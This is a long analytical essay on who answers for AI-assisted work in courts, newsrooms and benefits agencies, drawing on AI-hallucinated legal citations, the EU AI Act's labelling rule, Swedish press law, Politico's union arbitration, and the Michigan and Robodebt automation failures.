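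Language models have made it easy to break the rules for court filings by accident. The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, of court decisions about filings that relied on material an AI invented. One of the earliest is *Mata v. Avianca*, a June 2023 decision by a New York court about a lawyer who had cited fictitious cases from ChatGPT. By late December 2025 the database listed an estimated 712 decisions, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). On 10 October 2026 it listed 2,184, of which 1,492 were in the United States, according to the legal-software company Vaquill (2026). Between those dates, the database grew by about five cases a day.

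More people are using AI tools and courts are more alert, so the increase does not show that the tools are getting worse. American Legal Blogger (2026) counted licensed lawyers as the offenders in only 496 of the 1,598 cases known in June. Most of the other offenders were probably people without a lawyer.

Penalties vary widely. Citizen Digital's *Courts cracking down on AI-assisted legal briefs* describes a lawyer who, after his clerk found fabricated quotations in a draft, asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it. In May 2026 the judge fined him $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course, but still granted part of his motion. ComplexDiscovery (2026) reports much larger penalties, including a $30,000 fine from a federal appeals court and a total of $109,700 in sanctions and costs against one lawyer in Oregon.

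Judges have made the same mistake. In 2025 two federal judges, Julien Neals and Henry Wingate, withdrew rulings that contained serious errors and later told Senator Chuck Grassley that their staff had used AI in preparing them. Unlike the lawyers, they paid no fine. In February 2026 a federal appeals court criticised the use of AI in another ruling in a footnote. According to Legaltech Monitor (2026), Judge Edith Jones wrote that the public must not come to believe that federal judges "outsource our judgment to AI tools".

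For now, lawyers need to check AI output. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites research published in 2025 that found invented material in 17 to 33 per cent of answers from specialist legal research tools. It also reports a state court rule requiring filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist.

But whether an inquiry is reasonable depends on how reliable the tool is. Suppose a brief has 30 citations and looking them all up takes an hour. If the tool invents one citation in 100, about a quarter of such briefs contain at least one fake, and a lawyer who skips the check is careless. If it invents one in a million, she would find about one fake in 33,000 hours of checking. A court could then reasonably excuse her from looking, as it already excuses her from redoing a calculator's sums. Software can also do some of the checking, and Charlotin has built an automated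 reference checker. Even then, a rule that expressly requires verification would bind her until it was repealed.

An error-free research tool would make it easier for a lawyer to sign a filing, but she would still have to answer for it. The tool wouldn't show why her client was suing. A lawsuit can cite every case correctly and still be an attempt to ruin a competitor with legal fees, or rest on a story that the lawyer knows her client made up. If the court discovers this, it needs to be able to question and punish someone who had the power to refuse to file. Even after an honest mistake, someone would need to tell the court and correct the record.

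### A machine or no judge at all

All this assumes that people can get a human judge if they want one. *Interacting with AI at Work* (Solovey, Flanagan and Chen, 2025), a study of British judges' views of AI, describes growing backlogs and delays that keep ordinary people from justice. Bridget McCormack, president of the American Arbitration Association and a former chief justice of Michigan, is among those trying to build an alternative. Feiner writes in *All rise for JudgeGPT* that an AI decision-maker would make mistakes but would not have more cases than it had time to hear. The problem McCormack describes is real, though her organisation sells such a service.

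Suppose 1,000 people each have a good claim for £500, and cost and delay stop 900 of them from going to court. A judge who is right 95 per cent of the time gets 95 people their money. If all 1,000 could use a cheap machine that is right 90 per cent of the time, 900 would get theirs. The machine would also attract bad claims, and if another 1,000 people brought those, 100 defendants would wrongly have to pay. Even so, far more people would get the right result than under a court that most claimants can't use.

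This argument is much weaker when the state brings the case. A prosecutor who can't get a human judge can drop the charge, and the defendant is no worse off. People quoted in Village Magazine make a similar distinction, saying that one could accept a cheap AI tool for a £500 dispute over a second-hand car, but not for sending someone to prison or taking their children into care.

For small claims, a court could let the machine decide first and give either side a month to ask for a human judge, who would hear the case afresh. Most people might never ask. But a government with a cheap machine might stop paying for judges, until the wait for one was so long that asking was no longer a realistic option. A legislature could prevent this by setting a maximum wait and suspending the machine's power to decide whenever the courts exceeded it.

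## Journalism: vouching for what is published

A newspaper editor vouches for an article to the public, much as a lawyer vouches for a filing to a court. Suppose the benefits official tells a local reporter that her department gives her 20 seconds to read each claim. The reporter obtains a work schedule that supports this, an AI system drafts the article, and the editor publishes it. Between them, the people in the newsroom have done four jobs.

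| Newsroom job | Nearest of the six jobs | In this story | If the machine never erred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifying facts | Checking | Comparing the 20 seconds with the schedule | Nobody would need to do it |
| Choosing what is news | Deciding | Putting the story ahead of a new football stadium | The choice would remain, though the editor could delegate it |
| Dealing with sources | Building trust | Persuading the official to talk and keeping her name secret | Part of it would remain |
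| Answering for publication | Approving, bearing responsibility | Publishing the story and facing any complaint or lawsuit | It would remain |

Verification exists because reporters, sources and machines get things wrong. If a machine had certainly got the 20-second limit right, checking it again would add nothing. Machines can already verify some claims well. In the fact-checking experiment with Wikipedia statements, the estimates for a mid-2026 model suggested that most statements should be left to the AI. News is harder to verify, because a fact like the 20-second limit may not appear anywhere online until the reporter finds it.

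Facts alone can't determine whether the story matters more than the stadium. If the editor let software order the page by predicted readership, she would be choosing popularity as her standard. Even if the predictions were perfect, someone could still object that popularity was the wrong standard.

Even if every word of the article is true, people may have good reason to complain about it. The official may say that a detail let her manager guess who had talked. A claimant may recognise his own medical history in it. Somebody has to hear these complaints, decide whether to change the article and, if necessary, defend it in court.

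### A label or an editor

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(4) of the EU's AI Act has required organisations to disclose that text is AI-generated or AI-altered if they publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest. A publisher does not have to disclose this if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for it.

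The European Commission's (2026) guidelines on the article define human review as a deliberate examination of the content by someone with relevant knowledge, who must at least check the facts. Editorial control requires the authority to approve, alter or reject the text based on its substance. Spell-checking, automated review and cursory approval don't count. If one AI system writes articles, another edits them and a person corrects the grammar, the articles need a label. An article also needs one if AI makes substantive changes after the editor has signed off. A publisher that breaks the rule can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (for small businesses, whichever is lower).

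The review requirement is largely for catching errors. If software became better at checking facts than anyone in the newsroom, the publisher would need a person to check them only to qualify for the exemption. The requirement for editorial responsibility would still have a purpose, because people could object to an accurate article.

The exemption is slightly odd given the label's purpose. According to the code of practice that the European Commission (2026) published in June, the label is meant to inform people of a text's artificial origin and does not indicate whether the text is trustworthy. An editor who reads an AI-written article doesn't change its origin. The exemption makes more sense if readers need the label less when they can hold someone responsible for the article.

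A regulator can also find that person or organisation more easily than evidence of a careful review. The code is voluntary, and media companies that already follow editorial standards can rely on their existing procedures. Other signatories must identify who holds editorial responsibility, publish contact details, and describe the staff and procedures they use for review. But they don't have to document the review of each article, so an editor who skims 60 AI-written articles an hour may leave the same records as one who reads six properly.

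### One editor for every word

The EU lets a company hold editorial responsibility, but Swedish newspapers must name a person. *The Freedom of the Press Act* (1949) requires the owner of a periodical to appoint a responsible editor who lives in Sweden and whose name normally appears in every issue. Nobody may print anything in the paper against the editor's will, and any agreement that limits this power is void.

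In return, she is liable for offences committed through what the paper prints. The law treats her as having known the contents and allowed their publication, so she can't escape liability by proving that she never read the article. *Publications based on crimes*, an analysis of Swedish media law, says she is normally the only person liable. It lists journalists, sources and technical staff among those immune, with exceptions for some grave crimes against national security and some publication of confidential information.

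This arrangement could easily turn the editor into a moral crumple zone, but she can stop any article, which gives her the control that Elish's operators lacked. Swedish law makes her liable even for a sentence she didn't know about, as part of a job she agreed to take, though blaming her for it could be unfair. If the owner appointed her "for appearance's sake", or she was manifestly incapable of using her powers, the owner is liable instead.

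A paper that published 5,000 AI-written articles a day would test that rule. Its editor could not read them all, but she could refuse to publish any about crime or named children, and she could switch the system off. A court might have to decide whether such broad powers made her more than a figurehead.

The role makes particular sense in a country that bans censorship. Swedish authorities may not examine a newspaper before it is printed and can bring a case over its contents only after publication, so they need to know who is responsible for those contents.

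She may have to answer for accurate articles too. To defend herself against a defamation charge, she must show both that the circumstances justified publishing the information and that it was true or there were reasonable grounds for it. Suppose an error-free machine reports that a benefit claimant was once treated for alcoholism. If the paper had no good reason to tell its readers, the report's truth would not be enough to protect her. The Act also makes it an offence to publish certain secret information, even if it is accurate.

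For books, the Act lists who can be liable, starting with the author and continuing through the editor, publisher and printer to the distributor. The list allows for anonymous authors. It would presumably also work for a book written by a machine, because liability would pass to the publisher.

### Nobody read the summaries

Politico, the American political news company, is a well-documented case of what can go wrong when nobody does these jobs. The company published AI-written "Live Summaries" of the 2024 Democratic National Convention and the vice-presidential debate. It also gave paying subscribers a tool that wrote 500-word policy reports and cited articles by its journalists. The journalists' union went to arbitration and won in November 2025.

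The findings are public mainly through the union's own account, NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025). Politico published the summaries near the top of its homepage without human editing and did not correct them, although they contained factual errors and lacked context. Nobody reviewed the reports for subscribers either, and they contained "glaring errors". Techdirt's *Politico's Union Journalists Win Key Ruling In Battle Against Lazy, Undercooked AI* adds that the report tool confused politicians with one another.

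The journalists' contract required Politico to give 60 days' notice and negotiate before introducing AI tools that would materially affect their jobs or could lead to layoffs. It also required human oversight of any AI used in newsgathering and compliance with Politico's ethical standards. The arbitrator found that Politico had broken these terms. He wrote that if accuracy and accountability were the baseline, AI as Politico had used it "cannot yet rival the hallmarks of human output".

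The word "yet" fits accuracy better than accountability. A better model could have named the right politicians, but the company would still have needed to give readers someone to complain to and make someone at Politico correct the summaries. It could have done both without improving the model.

Politico later agreed to close the report tool and not to bring back the summaries, according to NewsGuild's *POLITICO agrees to shut down both AI tools*. Politico had to answer to its staff because they had a contract. Neither subscribers who had relied on a faulty report nor the politicians whom the tool had confused had any part in the arbitration.

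The union also had jobs to protect, which gave it a reason to stress the machine's mistakes. But some of these contracts would require a person even if the machine made no mistakes. In 2024, journalists at the publisher Ziff Davis negotiated a clause, quoted by Nieman Lab, that requires any AI-generated content to have "the editorial review of human beings with editing responsibilities".

Politico's readers could at least learn about the failure because the union pursued it. According to iMEdD Lab, the Digital News Report 2026 found that in Greece, wrong or unverified AI content had reached published stories and journalists seldom disclosed their use of AI. Without that disclosure, readers don't know to ask who checked the AI content.

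### Trusting a record

People say they prefer news made by people. The Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at the University of Oxford, surveyed people in six countries for its *Generative AI and news report 2025*. According to Digital Content Next, a publishers' trade body, 62 per cent were comfortable with news made entirely by humans, 43 per cent with news made mostly by humans with help from AI, 21 per cent with news made mostly by AI with some human oversight, and 12 per cent with news made entirely by AI.

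Adding human oversight to AI-made news raised comfort by nine percentage points, and putting people in charge of most of the work raised it by another 22. Respondents seem to care more about who makes the news than about whether someone supervises the AI. But "some human oversight" could mean anything from a careful fact-check to a glance, and the survey measured comfort, not trust.

These figures also cannot show whether a line such as "reviewed by an editor" would restore trust in an AI-written article. In the experiments on other kinds of decision, a brief review by a human judge reassured people, but a company's overseer did not. Readers might see an editor as more like the judge or more like the overseer.

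Readers may eventually stop caring who wrote an article if its publisher is nearly always right. People judge a weather forecast by whether it is right, and few know who prepared it. Readers also have limited goodwill toward human journalists. The Reuters Institute (2026) surveyed almost 100,000 people in 48 markets and found trust in news at its lowest level since the institute began measuring it in 2015.

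The same survey gives this view some support. Weekly use of AI chatbots for news rose from 7 to 10 per cent, and 44 per cent of active users trusted AI-generated news, according to The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low*. However, people who already trust chatbots are more likely to use them, so these figures don't show that using chatbots creates trust. Only 4 per cent regularly clicked through to the original sources, so few users can be basing their trust on their own checks.

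A reader also learns much less about a news site's accuracy than about a forecaster's. Suppose she reads ten stories a day and knows enough to judge one in 50 of them, or 73 a year. If a site gets one story in 200 wrong, she will notice an error about once every three years. At a site that gets one in 50 wrong, she will notice about three every two years. After a year she could easily mistake the worse site for the better one.

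Readers would learn faster how accurate a site is if it published corrections, but then somebody has to investigate complaints and admit mistakes. Politico didn't correct its summaries, and a site that never corrects anything can look more accurate than one that does. Readers can reasonably trust a machine with a good record, but they need someone outside it to make sure that record is accurate.

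A good record also does not help the person whom an article harms. If a site wrongly reports that a teacher stole from her school, she needs someone who can publish a correction and pay damages, even if the site's previous 10,000 stories were correct.

### The source and the room

After losing the arbitration, Politico's management told staff in a statement that machines can't "sit in the room or walk the hallways, build trust with sources" (Ponsford, 2025, *Politico journalists fight back over AI tools that published ‘glaring errors’*). The company was defending its wider use of AI at the time, so it had no obvious reason to exaggerate what machines couldn't do, though it did want to reassure its journalists.

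The benefits official took a risk when she spoke to the reporter. Under Swedish law, anyone who helps produce a newspaper must generally keep a source's identity secret, and can go to prison for up to a year for revealing it. Public authorities may not normally try to find out who spoke, or punish someone for speaking. A Swedish benefits department therefore could not lawfully search its staff's emails just to find out who had mentioned the 20 seconds. Exceptions include serious crimes against the state and cases in which a court considers the source's identity exceptionally important.

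A promise of secrecy means more to the official if somebody will suffer for breaking it, even though an error-free machine might keep her secret better than a reporter who gossips. The reporter could go to prison, and no source would talk to her again. The reporter can also weaken her promise by using AI carelessly. If she pastes her interview notes into an outside company's chatbot, the official's safety depends partly on a company the official never agreed to trust.

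Reporters are also valuable because they can be present at an event, while a machine can summarise only what somebody has told it or recorded. It could produce a flawless account of a council meeting from the video and miss the argument in the corridor afterwards. A camera in the corridor would record such arguments, but the councillors might then have them somewhere else. Some of the reporter's advantage comes from people letting her in and answering her questions, and that advantage could shrink if they became used to talking to machines.

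The reporter can also be a witness. Before the article appears, she could sit beside the official for an hour and time each file with a stopwatch. If the department denied the story, the editor could ask how she had timed the files, and a court could make her answer the same question under oath.

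## Public services: exercising public power over a person

The warehouse worker can't take his claim to another benefits department, because a statute gives the power to award the benefit to a single office. A bank, by contrast, can let almost any employee turn down a loan, and a rejected customer can try another bank. If the department refuses the benefit, the claimant can only ask a tribunal or court to review the refusal. A court will examine how the official reached the decision, asking whether she held the power to make it, whether she addressed the question set by the statute, and whether she knew enough to answer it.

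A correct refusal can therefore be unlawful. Suppose a disability claim is sent to the wrong person, a clerk in the pensions office who has no power over such claims, and he refuses the claim for the same reasons the official would have given. A company could treat this as an internal mistake, but here a court can set the refusal aside and make the department start again. When a statute requires a particular official to decide or approve, the decision is lawful only if she does so.

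### The person the statute names

In *Barnard v National Dock Labour Board* (1953), a London port manager suspended dockers during a dispute. The power to suspend them belonged to the local dock labour board, which had passed it to him. The Court of Appeal held that the board could not hand over a power to discipline people, so the suspensions had no legal effect, whatever the men had done.

Courts accept that civil servants act in a minister's name, since no minister could read every file. A computer is not a civil servant, and Solicitors Journal's *AI and public law* warns that letting a computer make the decision risks being unlawful delegation. But Parliament can authorise computers to decide, as it did for British benefits in the Social Security Act 1998, because the limit on delegation protects the legislature's own choice of decision-maker.

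A department can also respect the limit in form only. In an internal email released by Australia's Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026), staff explain that a delegate decides which level of aged care a person may receive but must follow methods that the rules prescribe. Liao, in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway*, reports that an algorithm has determined the final result since November 2025 and that requests for review have risen nearly sixfold. Staff can now escalate a case but still lack full power to override the result. *What are human assessors good for*, in The Medical Republic, describes a Senate hearing at which Senator David Pocock asked what the point of the assessors was. The delegate's authority may make the result lawful, but the delegate has almost nothing to decide. Crick calls an arrangement like this de facto delegation.

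### Discretion in Germany, impact in Canada

Germany's general law on administrative procedure has allowed fully automated decisions since 1 January 2017, according to Ludwigs and Velling. Section 35a, reproduced in Lexmea's *Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*, requires that another legal provision permit the automation and that the authority have neither discretion nor any margin of judgement. Under Gesetze Bayern's *§ 10a Vollständig automatisierter Erlass von Bescheiden*, for example, a regional broadcaster may fully automate broadcasting fee notices if they involve no discretion or margin of judgement. A separate provision allows full automation for social benefits if there is no reason for an official to handle the individual case.

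Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which the Treasury Board issued in 2019, requires federal departments to fill in a questionnaire about an automated decision system. The answers place the system on one of four levels, based on how serious and lasting the harm from its decisions could be. The system may decide alone at the two lower levels, but a human must make the final decision at the two higher levels.

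The two rules would probably sort some invented cases differently, assuming that a German law permitted automation wherever section 35a allows it.

| Decision | Germany's general rule | Canada's directive |
|---|---|---|
| Renew a permit for a fixed fee | Machine may decide | Machine may decide |
| Waive a small late fee for a good reason | Official | Machine may decide |
| Stop a family's only income because their savings exceed a fixed limit | Machine may decide | Official |
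| Judge whether a man with epilepsy can reasonably be expected to work | Official | Official |

Germany's rule comes close to the error-free machine test, because where the law leaves no choice, a person's job is mostly checking. Part of the case for Canada's rule depends on machines making errors, such as misreading a family's savings, and would disappear if they made none.

Each rule can be avoided. A German legislature that wanted to automate the epilepsy claim could replace "reasonably be expected to work" with a fixed number of lost days, which would remove the discretion and the exceptions it allowed. In Canada, the department that wants the system also answers the questions about how much harm it could do, so it could understate that harm.

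### What the official knew about the machine

When a person takes a meaningful part in a British decision, the data-protection safeguards for solely automated decisions do not apply. The law firm Pinsent Masons says this is why organisations configure many AI systems to recommend instead of decide. The claimant then has to rely on older law. Samiul Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, argues that one part of it, the duty to inquire, covers what a public authority knew about its AI system. (He is not the Huq who proposed a right to a well-calibrated machine decision.)

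The duty comes from a House of Lords case reported in 1977. Tameside council had agreed to replace its grammar schools, which select pupils by ability, with comprehensive schools. After an election, the new council decided to keep the grammar schools. It had little time to select pupils before the school year began, and teachers were threatening not to cooperate. The education secretary considered the decision unreasonable and ordered the council to carry out the earlier plan.

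In reviewing that order, Lord Diplock asked whether the minister had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information he needed. The right question was whether the difficulties made it unreasonable for the council to go ahead, not whether its selection procedure was satisfactory. The minister knew about the teachers' threat but had not found out whether the council could select pupils reasonably well without them.

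In the warehouse worker's claim, the official should ask whether he can reasonably be expected to work, not only whether his score falls below the threshold. To answer that, she needs to know about his job and his seizures. Huq would add that, if the system materially influenced her decision, she also needs to know whether it is suitable and reliable, for instance whether anyone had tested it on people whose seizures come at night. How much the department must find out would depend on the statute and on how heavily the official relies on the output.

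An official with 20 seconds for each file couldn't investigate any of this, but the duty to do so falls on the public authority. The department could test the system once and give every official the results. *Judicial Review of Public Data Gaps* examines whether the same duty can support challenges to public bodies that fail to collect systemic information. A department that had never counted its system's errors would be an obvious candidate for such a challenge.

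However, courts give authorities wide discretion over how much to inquire. In a 2014 case about the reburial of Richard III, the High Court said that further inquiries might be sensible without being legally necessary. A court intervenes only if no reasonable authority could have thought it knew enough to decide. The legal scholar Paul Craig doubts that this standard is strict enough for AI. Huq thinks it is strict enough, because the more an authority relies on a system, the more a rational decision depends on knowing whether the system works.

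*The Tameside Duty Under the Adults At Risk Policy* (Kumar-Banerjee, 2026) describes a 2025 ruling that suggests the duty is already heavier when the home secretary detains migrants who show initial evidence of severe mental illness. Even so, Huq's argument would be stronger against a department that knew nothing about its system than against one that had tested it badly.

If a system had a long record without errors, the department could cite that record to answer Lord Diplock's second question. It would still have to answer the first, because a system can correctly answer a different question from the one the statute requires the department to decide.

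### Michigan: overpaid or dishonest?

The often-quoted error rate of 93 per cent for Michigan's fraud system came from a state review of some of the computer's cases, not from an audit, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016) reports that the state's audit found the agency needed to better explain to people why it had accused them.

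The 44 per cent figure comes from the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). It covers people who received a fraud penalty between October 2013 and August 2015 and did not appeal, and it gives a lower figure for the computer alone.

| Who made the finding | Cases | Share reversed | Approximate number reversed |
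|---|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |

The figures don't show what share of the computer's errors investigators caught, because they include only people who ended up with a penalty, not those an investigator cleared. Suppose the computer sent investigators 100 accusations, of which 85 were wrong. If they cleared 73 of the wrongly accused and upheld everything else, 12 of the remaining 27 findings would be wrong, or 44 per cent, and they would have caught 86 per cent of the errors. But the computer may have sent them stronger cases, of which only 44 per cent were wrong, and then they could have reached the same result without catching any errors.

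The comparison does show that nearly 10,000 wrong findings went out although an investigator had taken part. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) helps explain why. By May 2017 the agency had reversed 6,872 findings that had involved staff. In 72 per cent of them, it had averaged the claimant's wages over a whole quarter. A woman who earned $6,500 in the first six weeks and then lost her job would appear to have earned $500 in each of the 13 weeks, including those in which she claimed benefit. An investigator could apply this method correctly and still wrongly accuse her of fraud. In another 15 per cent of the reversals, the agency learned something new by contacting the claimant.

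In the final review, most of the people whose findings the agency reversed had received money they were not entitled to, but had not intended to commit fraud. The computer had often been right about the overpayment, but nobody had done the job of interpreting it, which meant working out whether the person had lied or had filled in a form wrongly.

In August 2015, Michigan stopped letting the computer make fraud findings. The agency's director moved to "special projects" in January 2017 (Associated Press, 2017), and the agency began refunding more than $20.8 million. The new director said she wanted to "focus on the problems and fix them, not to place blame". That is a sensible way to run an agency, but people the state had wrongly called fraudsters could also reasonably ask who had allowed a computer to make those findings.

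### Robodebt: who decided and who answered

Australia's Robodebt scheme also relied on averages. From 2015, the government used it to try to recover supposed overpayments of benefits going back to 2010 (Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, 2023). Suppose a man earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then earned nothing and claimed benefit for the other half. His yearly income of A$26,000 averaged A$1,000 a fortnight, so he appeared to have hidden income while he was out of work and received a demand for money he didn't owe.

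The agency could raise a debt only if it was satisfied that the person had been overpaid in a particular fortnight, which a yearly average can't establish. LSJ, an Australian legal magazine, explains that the system in effect left recipients to prove that they owed nothing. Nobody decided, in the sense the law required, whether this man had been overpaid. The software had divided his income correctly, so the debt didn't come from a calculation error.

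The people who adopted the method had made the decision that mattered. The Department of Human Services developed the scheme, the minister for social services put it forward, and Cabinet approved it. According to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, the method was inaccurate and did not comply with the Social Security Act. The commission also described business rules that left the system with "no ability to move outside of specific and defined action" (quoted in iTnews, *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*).

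In IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, the lawyer Raymond Sun sums up the Commission's key message as "There should have been a human in the loop". The example of Michigan's investigators suggests that this might not have been enough. A person whose job was to apply the average would have sent the same demands. The scheme needed someone with the authority to say that averaging didn't settle the legal question, and managers who had to listen. The Commission accordingly recommended ways for frontline staff to report problems, and a system for bringing important tribunal rulings to senior officials. Without such a system, a claimant can win an appeal while the department keeps using the same method on everyone else.

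The government continued the scheme for nearly three years after heavy public criticism began. In 2020 it settled a class action and cancelled every debt that was based on averaging. It took much longer to establish which individuals should be held responsible for the mistake.

The Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which published its findings on 11 March 2026. According to its *Operation Myrtleford executive summary*, two of them had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One had intentionally misled officials preparing the proposal for Cabinet in 2015, and the other had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The Anti-Corruption Commission cleared the other four. It did not refer anyone to prosecutors, partly because a criminal court could not have used key admissions from its investigation.

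The people cleared by the NACC investigation included Scott Morrison, who proposed Robodebt as a minister and later became prime minister. Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption* explains that he was entitled to rely on his department's advice. Morrison said the advice was wrong and that he had "relied upon, and followed" it, according to AAP's *'Grossly disappointing': robodebt victim's despair*.

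Fair blame requires both control and knowledge. The minister had control but, on these findings, lacked knowledge, while officials who knew more could not have approved the scheme themselves. A finding about corruption doesn't settle whether a minister should answer politically for what his department did. The Royal Commission also wanted the public service to be able to investigate and discipline former agency heads, so that they could not avoid discipline by leaving. In *Access to Welfare Justice After the Robodebt Royal Commission*, Carney thinks later reforms protect individuals better but do little about the structural causes of such schemes.

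### Working to a target

One of those causes is pressure to process more cases. Information Age's *'Crude and cruel': shameful Robodebt findings laid bare* reports that the department removed people from the process so it could make as many interventions in a week as it had previously made in a year.

Similar pressure can make a review useless even when the department keeps the reviewer. Suppose the benefits official has three minutes for each file and a target of 140 a day. Accepting a recommendation takes one click, but rejecting it takes an extra 15 minutes of writing, so four rejections in a day would leave her 20 files short. She can still disagree, but she has to explain to her manager why she keeps missing the target.

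In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, the psychologist Nicolas Spatola (2026) argues that such conditions gradually change how officials judge. In his experiments, people came to rely more on systems that gave them direct answers than on those that helped them deliberate. When the system later gave wrong guidance, this reliance made them worse at noticing even obvious errors. A department that measured only speed would miss this problem and judge the first months a success.

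Spatola cites experiments rather than records from government offices, so the evidence doesn't show how quickly a benefits official's judgement would decline. But the DWP recognises the danger. In its risk assessment for its medical matching tool, it accepted that agents' decisions could become less meaningful if they simply followed the tool's suggestions, according to Computer Weekly's *Everything, everywhere, all at once*. Spatola wants agencies to test whether staff can still detect failures after long use of a system, and to make sure that staff can override it in practice.

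AUSPUBLAW's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025) discusses the law professor Adam Samaha's argument that rubber-stamping can sometimes keep decisions acceptably good without using too many resources. This is plausible when an overworked official would otherwise recheck a very reliable calculation. The argument is weak when the statute requires her to judge something the calculation doesn't settle, because rubber-stamping would then mean skipping the decision itself.

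### Pay quickly, refuse in person

Delay also harms people. A claimant with no savings may have borrowed money for food or lost his flat by the time a correct award arrives ten weeks later. In a speech, Lord Sales, a justice of the UK Supreme Court, pointed out that automation can speed up decisions, target help at those who need it most and sometimes improve accuracy. Even the Robodebt report accepted that automation can make decisions more consistent and accurate "when done well", according to CDOTrends' *The Robodebt Scandal*. People who can't afford a lawyer benefit more than most when the first decision is correct.

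A department could therefore let the system approve clear claims and leave every refusal to an official. Suppose 7,000 of 10,000 claimants plainly qualify, and the system pays them on the day they apply. Reading all 10,000 claims at three minutes each would have taken officials 500 hours. If they spend those hours on the remaining 3,000 instead, each claim gets ten minutes. If 1 per cent of the automatic awards are wrong, 70 people receive money they weren't due, but an official examines every claim before anyone is refused an income.

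This works well for benefits, where a wrong award mainly costs the public money. It would not suit permission to build a factory, because an approval can harm the neighbours as much as a refusal harms the applicant.

An automatic approval can conceal a partial refusal. In Australian aged care, for example, a person may be given a level of support that is too low for her needs. The computer would record an approval, although she had been denied part of what she asked for. A rule that requires a human to decide refusals should therefore also cover awards of less than the full claim.

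The official may also start to treat a file's arrival on her desk as a recommendation to refuse it. To detect this, the department could mix in a few hundred of the clear claims without telling her which they are. It would already have paid those claimants, so her review would not delay their money. If she began refusing them, her manager would know something was wrong.

Doubtful claims could still wait for months if the department used automation to cut staff. The department could set a deadline after which it pays a claimant provisionally until an official decides. But the claimant might have to repay the money if the official refused the claim, so he would need to know this before spending it.

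Refusals differ in the human work they need. If a claim arrives after a deadline that allows no exceptions, the official can only check the date, and an error-free machine could refuse the claim without her.

Where refusing a benefit needs an official, demanding it back must need one too. Otherwise, software could award a benefit in a day and demand it back three years later, which would only postpone the refusal. Michigan and Robodebt both concerned money that people had already received. An official should have to examine the evidence for each period before the department demands repayment, and contact the claimant before anyone accuses him of fraud. Where the overpayment was the department's own mistake, the law could let him keep the money.
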